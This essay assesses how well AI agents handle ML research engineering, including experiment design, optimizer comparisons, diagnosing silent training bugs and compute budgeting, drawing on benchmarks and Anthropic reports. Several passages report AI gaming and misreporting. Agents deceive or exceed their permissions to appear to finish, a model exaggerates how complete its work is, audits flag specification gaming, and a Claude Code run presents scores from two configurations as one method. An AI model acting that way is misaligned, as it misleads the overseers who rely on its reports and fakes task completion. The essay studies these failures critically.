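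The results are also a few months old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents newer evidence from METR's tests of public models and adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tests of open-ended work also exist, such as the six-day research trials discussed later in connection with long projects.

### Anthropic's 76%

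The best evidence that agents can manage without a clear specification comes from Anthropic. The company sorts its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

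This measure is much more realistic than a GitHub benchmark because the work was real, the code was mostly private, and no one had filtered out the confusing requests. The rise from about 26% to 76% is also too large to attribute to a change in what people asked for. Vague requests now seem to be much less of an obstacle to agents than they were in 2025.

The measure depends on another Claude, which reads each session and decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. An engineer who accepts a wrong conclusion makes no correction, so the session can look like a success. This is a concern because Anthropic's own list of Mythos 5.1's shortcomings includes stating easy-to-check guesses as facts, exaggerating how complete its work is and failing to verify important claims. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks often resorted to deception, or went beyond what they were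 allowed to do, to finish the task or appear to finish it. The standard is also strict about corrections, so a session in which the engineer redirected the agent once and then got an excellent result may well count as a failure.

Anthropic's example of an open-ended task suggests that the category includes debugging. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

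The work was impressive, but the test of success was clear. The jobs had to stop crashing, and Claude could check after every change whether they had. The engineer had left out the method and most of the background, and Claude supplied both. If most of the open-ended sessions resemble this one, the 76% mainly measures how well agents deal with missing details and unknown causes. It would be much weaker evidence of how well they handle the optimizer recommendation, where no comparable test shows whether the engineer got it right. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown showing how typical this example is.

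### Choosing the goal

In an article, Anthropic describes three levels of responsibility that its staff take on as they gain experience. A junior employee might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic credits Claude with the first two kinds of work but says that large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

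In tests on biological research, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tends to present overly optimistic plans and that it extends whatever framing the user supplies instead of challenging it, "such that weak questions produce weak answers". An agent with the same habit might respond to the optimizer question with a thorough comparison of ten optimizers and never mention that the model is short of good data. This is a guess, since the evidence comes from a different field, but a GitHub issue can't reveal that sort of failure.

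How much this matters depends on how many goals research needs. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, a few people could set directions for a very large number of agents. That seems plausible for fixing what breaks, but less so for deciding what to scale up, where a poor choice can occupy most of a company's chips for months.

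After choosing a goal, the engineer has to build a measure that an agent can use to hill-climb toward it. For the optimizer question, they might pick a small model, fix the number of chips and hours, and decide how large a difference in loss would justify switching. They would also want to check that the small model ranks a few optimizers in the same order as the full-size results the team already has. METR notes that some research can rely on cheap stand-ins like this, but that a company may have to spend millions of dollars before it can see how well a new training method performs. Once the small model exists, an agent can do thousands of runs on it, but if the model ranks the optimizers wrongly, the extra runs won't reveal the mistake.

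## Choosing and designing experiments

With an agreed measure and a small model that ranks known optimizers correctly, the engineer still has to decide which runs to launch. Two engineers with the same chips could reach opposite conclusions about the new optimizer just because one compared it with a badly tuned baseline.

Sometimes no experiment is worth running. Suppose a full-scale training run costs $10 million, and the engineer sees a 30% chance that a new optimizer would cut that cost by 5%. Knowing for certain would save 0.3 × 0.05 × $10 million = $150,000 on average, so a $50,000 trial makes sense and a $500,000 trial doesn't. If nobody can get the optimizer working on the company's machines before the training run starts, even a cheap trial is pointless for now.

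### Designing the optimizer comparison

Suppose the candidate is Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun contest, and the team uses AdamW, the usual variant of Adam for language models. AdamW's update is θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλθ. Here m and v are Adam's two running averages, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step by an amount that depends on λ. AdamW scales each parameter's step separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and transforms that matrix's gradient as a whole.

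A usable hypothesis is specific enough that it could turn out to be false and that the engineer knows what to record. "Muon is better" is too vague, but an engineer can test whether Muon reaches AdamW's final loss in at least 5% less time on the team's own data and chips.

An engineer comparing the Muon optimizer with an AdamW baseline can easily make the comparison unfair without meaning to. Muon's first run might fail, so the engineer spends a week trying 20 learning rates until it trains well. AdamW already works, so the engineer keeps last year's settings for it. If Muon then does better, the extra tuning may explain the result just as well as the choice of optimizer.

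Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the advantage of new optimizers. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers were about twice as fast as AdamW, using settings borrowed from GPT-3 for a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues changed only AdamW's learning rate in that recipe and made it up to 2 times as fast. After they carefully tuned every optimizer, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

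Comparing two optimizers at identical settings isn't fair. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. To isolate the effect of the optimizer, an engineer has to tune each one equally hard. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine kinds of setting to tune for a strong AdamW baseline. Trying three values of each in every combination would take 3⁹ = 19,683 runs. Wen and colleagues used coordinate descent, which adjusts one setting at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until nothing improves. One pass over nine settings with three values each takes only 19 runs, though it can miss combinations that work well together.

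A contest entry might also combine Muon with a new learning-rate schedule (the plan for raising and lowering the learning rate during a run) and new starting values for the parameters. If the engineer adopts all three changes and the loss falls, the team doesn't know which to keep. An ablation removes one change at a time and repeats the run, so here it takes four runs, one with all three changes and three with one removed.

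The result of an ablation can depend on which other components are switched on. In *WhatWorkedBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a document-search program with an option to record only whether a word occurs in a document, not how often. Turning this option on raised the search-quality score by 0.160 when a second option, which dampens high word counts, was off, but lowered it by 0.084 when the second option was on. They found sizeable reversals of this kind in 20 of their 30 datasets. Testing every combination avoids the problem but takes 2ᵏ runs for k components, or 8 runs for three components and 64 for six.

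Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model must read to reach a given loss, but the team lead cares about hours. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, AdamW needed only about 1.1 times as many tokens as the best alternatives. Those alternatives also take longer per step, by less than 10% in a good implementation, and an overhead close to 10% would cancel almost the whole gain.

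Loss may also be the wrong measure. A team that plans to fine-tune its model, training it further for particular uses, needs a model that doesn't degrade in the process. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the advantage in avoiding this degradation shifts from Muon toward AdamW as pretraining data grows.

The speed advantage shrinks with scale as well. It fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, and the team's real model may be hundreds of times larger. The engineer therefore needs trials at several sizes to see how the gain changes. Reusing settings from small models can reduce the compute needed. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes tuning three optimizers separately on models of 50 million parameters, then using the same settings at 2.7 billion. The trials also have to run to the end. Two optimizers'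 loss curves can cross late in training, so an engineer who stops early to save compute may choose the worse one.

Even careful studies can disagree about optimizers. Semenov and colleagues, working at about the same time as Wen and colleagues, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Their own runs used at least 400,000 tokens per step, while Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 or 100,000. This is a reason for engineers to test optimizers at the batch size their team will use.

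Before launching anything, the engineer should write down which result would make the team switch. For example, the team might adopt Muon if it takes 5% less time at both of the largest sizes, and otherwise keep AdamW. Without a rule, an engineer with mixed results could dismiss a failed Muon run as a fluke, or emphasize the size at which Muon won. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concerns a different sort of experiment but lists the same temptations, such as excluding runs by criteria chosen afterwards and leaving pilot studies unreported. The engineer also needs to run enough seeds to detect a 5% difference.

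### The experiment inside a GitHub issue

An issue-resolution task contains an experiment that other people have already designed. The hypothesis is that the patch fixes the fault, the baseline is the repository before the patch, and the hidden tests define both what is measured and which result counts as a fix. The agent therefore does not have to supply any of these.

Agents make small design choices while resolving an issue. A good agent writes a script that reproduces the bug and runs it before and after the edit, which is a controlled comparison with one changed factor. But such runs take so little time and compute that the agent never has to choose which comparisons to run.

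### Improving a published result

Some newer benchmarks require agents to beat an existing machine-learning result, which they can't do without running experiments. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 such tasks. In each one, the agent gets a research paper, its code and dataset, one H100 chip and the paper's reported score, which it has to beat.

Researchers tested GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) in two scaffolds. One was a standard design derived from METR's work, and the other was their own, which explores a tree of possible solutions, pursues the promising branches and backtracks from the rest. With four six-hour attempts at each task, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs in the standard scaffold and 33.9% in the new one. With two twelve-hour attempts, it reached 49.0% in the new one. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, from 24.5% to 30.2% in the six-hour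 runs, and did slightly worse with the new scaffold in the twelve-hour runs.

These percentages probably overstate how well the agents did. Any improvement counts as a success, however small, and the benchmark uses the baseline score from the paper without rerunning the baseline. The agent can spend twelve hours tuning its own version while the published one gets no further tuning, which is the same mistake as tuning Muon more than AdamW before comparing them. In each configuration, the five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, and in six of the eight configurations the median task showed no improvement.

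*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets a harder problem, in which the agent has to invent its own method. It takes five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its code, leaving the datasets, scoring programs and older baselines. The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting.

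GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model fees per attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Its one success was an 11.5% improvement on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models. That figure averages two measures, and by the published scores the agent was about 31% better than the baseline on one and 8% worse on the other. Whether the run counts as a success therefore depends on which measure is used, and the benchmark's measure was chosen in advance.

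Some of the agents' failures came from poor experimental design. They changed several things at once, or altered the evaluation, and then couldn't tell whether they were making progress. They built on methods without checking that they could reproduce the baseline. They also explored very little. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every agent proposed a variation of the same recipe.

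The main obstacle, though, was getting experiments to work rather than designing them. In a separate test, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method, and the results were still poor. On a reinforcement-learning task, the hint was to train a generator of artificial practice data. The agent understood this and planned accordingly, but its generator never produced any data, and it scored 71 against the original method's 4,101.

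Later models completed more of the sub-tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) completed 62.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 43.2%, each with 24 hours, a $20 budget and its developer's own scaffold. Garikaparthi and colleagues still saw the same gap between the occasional excellent run and the typical one.

### Choosing what to try next

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill, tuning, in isolation. Each of its 30 tasks starts with a completed baseline run. Over five rounds, the agent reads the results and logs, proposes new settings and sees how they perform. Each run uses about a tenth of the normal training budget. A score of 0 means the agent matched the baseline, and 1 means it reached the result reported in the original paper or code repository.

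Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) scored 0.407 and beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 0.305. The best of three conventional tuning programs scored 0.018, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because they receive only settings and scores, while the agents also read the logs and a task description. Five trials is also very few for a program that starts with no knowledge of machine learning.

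The agents' advantage seems to come partly from prior knowledge and partly from learning during the task. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of each trial from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, which was still slightly better than the baseline.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared whole strategies for deciding what to try. It tested six research agents on 18 tasks in areas such as privacy and fairness, with 100 trials per run. All six used GPT-5.4 (March 2026), the same code editor and the same system for running experiments, so that only the strategy differed. The score is the improvement over the baseline as a share of the measure's full range.

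A simple hill-climber averaged 0.192, and the most elaborate agent, which searched a tree of ideas in stages and kept a journal, averaged 0.193. The hill-climber did best where small changes often helped and got stuck where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts by hill-climbing and branches out once progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208. They found no significant link between an agent's final score and the variety of solutions it tried. If hill-climbing can nearly match the best of the six strategies, a high score on such tasks doesn't require much skill at designing experiments.

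### Gaming the score

An agent that has to raise a number may do so without improving anything. Researchers call this specification gaming, and a crude example is writing the desired score into the evaluation code. Moukpe and colleagues checked for it with one program that searched the code for invented results and another that looked for the saved models and falling losses that real training produces. They also had a language model read the complete record of each run.

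In the standard scaffold, the audit flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the figures were 10.9% and 9.4%. In the new scaffold, it flagged no runs from either model. Nobody has established which part of the scaffold caused the difference, or how often the audit misses cheating or flags runs that did not cheat. Both models are more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

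Some gaming looks more like bad experimental design. In one ResearchGym task, the agent has to match images to captions in both directions. Claude Code ran one configuration that scored 79.0% from image to text and 0.1% from text to image, and another that scored 79.26% from text to image and 0.1% from image to text. It then reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues caught this and discarded the result. Reporting Muon's loss from one run and its speed from another would be the same mistake, and a program that checks only whether each number is genuine would not detect it.

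### Design or search

All four benchmarks leave more to the agent than a GitHub issue does, but none of them leaves it the whole design.

| Benchmark | Question and measure | Baseline | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaML-Bench | Set in advance | The score in the paper | Which changes to make to the code and training |
| ResearchGym | Set in advance | Working code, with scores | A new method and the experiments that develop it |
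| AgentHPOBench | Set in advance | One completed run | The next values for a list of settings |
| FML-bench | Set in advance | Working code, with scores | The next idea to try, within certain files |

In every row, the hypothesis is that some change will beat the baseline, and a program checks whether it did. The agent never has to ask whether the baseline is fair, the measure is the right one or the scale is large enough. The remaining work is mostly search, although ResearchGym also requires a good deal of invention. Careful comparisons within a run may still help the agent. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial gains on dozens of tasks from giving agents a system that plans an ablation for each design decision and records which decisions the evidence supported. But the final score doesn't show whether an agent succeeded by understanding its results or by trying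 enough things.

An experiment can identify the best configuration without accurately estimating the effect of each component. Ning and colleagues tested a statistical method on 22 tasks, each with 16 possible configurations, by measuring ten configurations and predicting the other six. The method picked the best configuration on 15 tasks, but on 13 of those, its estimate of at least one component's effect was off by more than a tenth of the range of scores. Picking the best configuration is enough for a speedrun, but an engineer who has to explain to the team lead why the Muon optimizer won, and whether it would still win with different data, also needs accurate estimates of the effects.

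In a later test by Ning and colleagues, the smaller of two DeepSeek V4 models predicted the effects better than a standard statistical model fitted to the same measurements on 11 of 12 tasks. Unlike the statistical model, the agent could read the program's code. The tasks are much simpler than comparing optimizers at several sizes, since they have only a handful of on-off options and no randomness.

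*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the design to the agent. The agent gets a question from a published study, such as how a language model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information sits, and must devise experiments, run them and state a conclusion. The scoring program compares the agent's claims with the study's findings using F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong claims and missed findings. The best agents, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50 out of 100, and most failures came from planning and drawing conclusions. However, the agent is still given the datasets, the evaluation criteria and a question already known to have an interesting answer.

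Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, tested how well models plan experiments, without having them run any. Seven models read the method from each of 300 papers and wrote a full experimental plan, which GPT-5.2 graded against the paper's own. The average score was 14.81 out of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did best with 18.62, and GPT-5.2, which was also the judge, scored 18.22. The models were reasonably good at deciding which kinds of experiment a paper needed but much worse at choosing datasets, baselines and metrics. Every model averaged below 3 out of 5 on each of these three. Web search didn't help overall, but a workflow that made models choose the datasets and baselines first, in a separate stage, raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47.

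Part of that weakness may come from the grading, since a sensible baseline that differs from the paper's could lose points. This result is still the most direct evidence on the choices that decide whether the comparison of Muon and AdamW is fair, and it covers models from 2025. The plans also leave out the hardest part, since a plan can get full marks for naming AdamW as the baseline even if the engineer then runs it with last year's learning rate.

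## Finding the cause of a failing training run

The engineer launches the runs for the optimizer comparison, and by the second morning one of the Muon runs has a loss 3% above the AdamW baseline. Muon may be worse at that model size, but a fault in the run could also produce the gap. The engineer has to rule out a fault before using the result.

### How runs fail

In a large training run, a framework such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM or Microsoft's DeepSpeed splits the model and the data among many chips, which exchange partial results many times in every step. If one chip stops, the others soon have to wait for its results.

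The easiest failure to notice is a crash, where the program stops with an error message. A chip may have run out of memory, or the code may have tried to combine two arrays whose sizes don't match. The message can still point to the wrong place. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, an account of the system that Amazon uses to check its training software, note that many crashes appear as generic communication errors. (This is a different Wen from the one in the optimizer study.)

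A run can also hang, meaning it keeps running without making progress. When the Amazon team first trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on several machines, the run never finished its first step. Every chip was busy and nothing appeared in the log, because one data exchange was still pending on a single chip.

Hardware faults cause both crashes and hangs, and they are routine in large runs. If the average chip fails once in five years, a run on 400 chips will lose one every four or five days, and a run on 10,000 chips will lose one every four or five hours. Engineers therefore save the state of the run regularly and restart from the last save. A damaged chip can also keep running but return wrong numbers, which is much harder to notice.

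Sometimes every part works as intended and the loss still rises, usually because the steps are too large. The simplest case is a model with one parameter θ and a loss of ½aθ², where a is the curvature. The gradient g is aθ, so the update θ ← θ − ηg, with learning rate η, multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. With a = 10 and a learning rate of 0.19, the factor is −0.9, and θ shrinks toward its best value of zero. With a learning rate of 0.21, the factor is −1.1. The loss grows by 21% at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 190 million times as large. A real network has a huge number of curvatures, and they change during training, so training can be stable for thousands of steps before it diverges.

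A silent bug leaves none of these signs. The program runs to the end, the loss falls, and the result is wrong.

### What the curves show

An engineer monitoring a training run watches a few curves, of which the loss is the most important. Another is usually the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over all parameters, which can spike before the loss does. Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, doesn't show whether the run is training correctly, but a drop can point to a slow chip or a data pipeline that can't keep up.

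These curves are good at exposing divergence and slowdowns, but they can take hours to reveal a silent bug. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. When the framework split the table across several chips, it computed a wrong mask and looked up the wrong entries. The loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of a correct run for a long time, and the gap in the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to reach 3%.

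Developers have no agreed rule for how large a gap indicates a bug, and according to Jiang and colleagues they typically settle on a few percentage points. An engineer who used a 3% threshold and compared the two runs for an hour would have declared the code correct. In the optimizer comparison, an engineer could instead mistake the bug's effect for a real difference between Muon and AdamW, because a 3% gap between them would be quite believable. The embedding bug has nothing to do with optimizers, but if it affected only the Muon runs, it could determine the result.

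### Halving the search

Suppose the team's training code was correct three months ago but is wrong now, after 1,024 changes. The engineer can find the change that broke it by bisecting. They first test the version after change 512. If it is wrong, the faulty change is among the first 512, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of candidates, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so ten tests find the faulty change.

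If each trial needs six hours of training before the bug shows, ten trials in sequence take 60 hours. With a unit test that covers the faulty code, each trial might take 30 seconds and the whole search five minutes. The engineer could also save time by using more chips. Testing 31 versions at once divides the changes into 32 groups of 32, and a second round of 31 finds the faulty change after a total of 12 hours, but this takes 62 runs instead of ten.

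Slow trials are also less reliable. A failing unit test is hard to misread, but a 3% difference between two loss curves is harder to interpret, especially since changing the seed also shifts the curves. If the engineer misjudges one trial in twenty, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a single mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

Bisecting also requires a version that used to work. The team's Muon code is new and has no such version, so the engineer has to compare it with something else. TTrace automates one such comparison. It runs a single training step twice from the same starting parameters and data, once on many chips and once with a simple single-chip program that the engineer trusts. It records the intermediate results of every part of the network and computes the relative difference ‖A − B‖/‖A‖ between the two versions, A and B, of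 each result, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in A.

Some difference is normal because chips round their numbers, and the rounding errors grow as they pass through the network. To estimate how much difference to expect, TTrace reruns the trusted program on inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. Differences much larger than those between the two trusted runs suggest a bug.

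A fault in the embedding table makes the output of every later layer wrong too, so at first nearly the whole network looks faulty. TTrace therefore gives each part of the network identical inputs in the two programs it compares, so that only the part containing the fault still produces different outputs. In this way it detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and three previously unreported ones.

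Comparing code with a trusted program works when both should compute the same thing. It can show that the multi-chip Muon code matches a single-chip version, but not that the single-chip version is correct or that the learning rate is sensible.

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers diagnosed, by hand, 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving trained models. The most common steps were switching settings on and off and building a smaller example of the fault, each used in more than 60% of cases. In about half, developers compared the output with another program's.

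### Small fixes, long searches

Bugs in training frameworks often have small fixes. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs, 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and nine from Megatron-LM. In 48% of them, the fix changed no more than ten lines. Typical fixes corrected a condition, passed a parameter properly or handled a new library version.

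Patches of this size would be typical of SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues also collected closed issues that developers had linked to merged pull requests, much as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench. With suitable tests, quite a few of the 308 could become benchmark tasks.

A bug's symptom often doesn't reveal which line to change. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behavior and failed installations, and Yu and colleagues found that nearly every kind of cause could produce any of them. One bug in Colossal-AI made the program load the same prompts repeatedly, and one in DeepSpeed gave different outputs for identical inputs with a fixed seed. Neither symptom identifies the faulty file. Reproducing a bug can also require many chips, and the cause may lie in the interaction between two components that each work on their own.

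Long searches were a minority, though, with only 6% of the issues staying open for more than a month and drawing more than ten comments. The sample probably understates the problem, since it contains only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, and a bug that makes a model only slightly worse can go unnoticed.

Wen and colleagues at Amazon cite a production platform on which engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose each escalated failure, and more than a day in 41.9% of cases. They also cite a production platform at Microsoft, where failures during model evaluation made up 24% of a sample of 400 but used 81% of the sample's chip time. In that sample, the average evaluation failure wasted about 13 times as much chip time as the average failure at other stages.

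### Where silent bugs lie

Plumbline is meant to find such faults before a long run starts. It checks each part of a run separately against a trusted reference, from the training text to the finished model that users will query. In September and October 2026, the Amazon team applied it to five newly released models on three open-source frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

| What goes wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
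|---|---|---|---|
| The training text or the loss mask differs from the model's official format | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash got no training on the token that ends a reply |
| Layers break when split across chips or under other settings | 14 | 6 | Some DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights received eight times their gradient |
| Failures depend on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Memory use grew with the square of the length, and the run stopped at step 2 |
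| Optimizer updates disappear or go to the wrong place | 7 | 4 | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed kept their value |
| A restarted run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost its count of steps |
| Conversion between file formats alters the model | 10 | 5 | Loading swapped rows and columns in 32 matrices |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to launch | 4 | 0 | A run never finished its first step |

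The loss mask marks the tokens that count toward the loss. In the GLM-5.3-Flash case, the mask left out one token per reply. The model still learned from the rest, so the loss fell as usual, but the model never learned when to end a reply. A falling loss shows that the model is fitting whatever text it receives, which may not be the text the engineer meant to supply.

The optimizer updates were lost to rounding. To save memory, the framework kept the weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.1, the numbers that bf16 can represent are about 0.0005 apart. An AdamW update is typically about the size of the learning rate, here 0.000005, so the updated weight rounds back to its old value. The loss still looked normal. A bug like this in the AdamW baseline would make Muon look better than it is.

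The restart problem is related to the crash in the optimizer project's saving program, but it was harder to notice because saving and loading both appeared to work. The resumed run's loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%, so the gap was far outside normal variation.

With the swapped matrices, the loss curve did contain a clue. The matrices were square, so the swap caused no shape errors. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and then the loss fell. Guessing evenly among 200,000 possible tokens gives a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2, so the model started out worse than random guessing. Anyone who knew roughly what loss to expect from a released model would have stopped the run at the first step. The run passed Plumbline's whole-run checks because they test whether training is stable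 and don't test the value of the loss.

At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed these whole-run checks. Separate checks of individual parts found 29 of the 32 first. One compares the gradients from a single step with those from the model's official code, and fails the step if the relative difference is more than four times the measured noise. In the step checks that the team examined, the difference was up to 3.44 times the noise in sound runs and at least 4.35 times the noise in faulty steps that failed. That margin is narrow, and milder faults could pass the check.

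Some checks need even less preparation but catch only some of the bugs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 checks on a new model with a single batch of data, typically in about a second. It checks, for example, that an untrained classifier with C classes starts with a loss close to ln C, that one optimizer step changes every trainable parameter, and that replacing one example in the batch does not affect the output for the others. Gwardys inserted artificial silent bugs into 191 models of unfamiliar design, and the library detected 78% of the bugs.

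In two collections of real silent bugs, only 3 of 28 and 3 of 18 were of a kind that a test of the model before training could catch. The reason is fairly clear for the 18, since most faults in the collection they came from were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks, while torchtest2 examines a model and one batch. The gap between 78% for artificial bugs and about 13% for real ones is a reason for caution about diagnosis benchmarks that rely on artificial bugs, because people tend to invent bugs that their tools can detect.

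### How well agents diagnose

A coding agent did much of the work in Plumbline. It chose which checks to run, formed a hypothesis from the records of a failed job, and looked for the test that would use the fewest resources to reject it. Plumbline identified the causes of all 61 problems and traced 50 of them to the faulty code.

In one case, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines ran out of memory when it received longer texts. Every chip in the last group had requested a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, and the log had no record of which operation was responsible. The size of these requests and their growth with text length suggested an operation whose memory use rises faster than the length. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, found the operation by reading the code and derived a formula for its memory use. The formula matched all 16 logged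 requests exactly. The search took about half an hour on one machine.

A human reviewer still approved the agent's plans, decided on critical changes and confirmed each problem, and Wen and colleagues don't report how often the agent would have gone wrong without this review. They also set the pass/fail rules in advance, so the agent never had to decide whether a difference was large enough to matter.

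EKKA provides a cleaner measurement, though for errors in serving models rather than training them. It gives agents the faulty program and a trusted one, and has them match corresponding parts and compare their outputs. On a set of real silent errors, its first guess at the faulty component was right 80% of the time, and one of its first five guesses was right 88% of the time. A diagnosis cost about $30 on average. Gu and colleagues describe one error that cut the Gemma 3 model's score on a common benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning. Developers misdiagnosed it for months.

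In both systems, the trusted reference removes much of the difficulty of finding silent bugs, because an agent that can compare two programs part by part gets a number at every stage that shows whether it is getting closer to the fault. A team that has just invented a new optimizer may have no such reference.

Claude also got a clear signal after every change when it debugged the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, and it found the cause in about two hours. Two hours would not have been enough for a single trial if the fault had taken six hours to become visible, as the embedding bug did.

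Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took a detour while investigating a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored poorly. A model was shown only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) won 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, 64% doesn't mean that the model is the better investigator, and the rise between the two models is more informative than either number.

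CoBench, another internal Anthropic test, comes closest to measuring diagnosis as research engineers practice it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, each problem gives a model the code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past moment in the company's history. The model has to find the root cause of an issue that Anthropic's engineers later solved. A model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified, which isn't in those materials. The model being tested doesn't have to write a patch, so CoBench scores diagnosis, the step that issue-resolution benchmarks make easy.

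The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites scores from Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a model Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher.

These scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If a third of the original problems were removed, Mythos Preview would have scored about 70% on the full set. The filter lowers Mythos Preview's score more than any other model's, so it is a little surprising that the newer Mythos 5 did worse.

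On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, but staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have lost points by running shorter investigations. A difference of a few points on CoBench probably doesn't mean much, but the gap between 62.8% and 85% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic counted the score as further evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers.

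The 85% is still Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody can check it by testing a model that does replace the staff. The problems may also be easier or harder than live ones. Messages in a snapshot could include a colleague's half-correct theory, which might help or mislead. Claude reran the crashing jobs with one setting changed, but a model working from a snapshot might be unable to do this, because a snapshot preserves the records of a failed job but presumably not the machines it ran on.

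Public tests of finding the cause of a failure mostly cover systems other than training runs. ITBench-AA, on Hugging Face, has 59 incidents in cloud services, such as a failed software rollout or a broken network connection. A model gets a snapshot of alerts and logs and has to name the smallest set of components that caused the incident. GLM-5.1 scored 40%, the highest among models with downloadable weights.

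In all these tests of diagnosis, somebody has already noticed that something is wrong. The engineer with the Muon run sees only a loss 3% above the baseline, which is an ordinary result, and the team lead hasn't asked anyone to spend time checking it for a bug. An agent could score 100% on CoBench and still report that Muon is worse, because nothing had prompted it to investigate.

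## Managing a compute budget

The engineer needs GPUs, the chips that do the training, to find out whether the 3% gap comes from a bug, but has already booked them for the rest of the comparison. An agent resolving a GitHub issue never has to choose between two uses of its hardware like this, because its tests take seconds and cost almost nothing. Machine-learning experiments take far longer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submitted about 150 jobs over ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Its median run took about 2.5 hours and its longest took six days. When runs take this long, an engineer has to decide which to run at the same time, which to stop early and which to skip.

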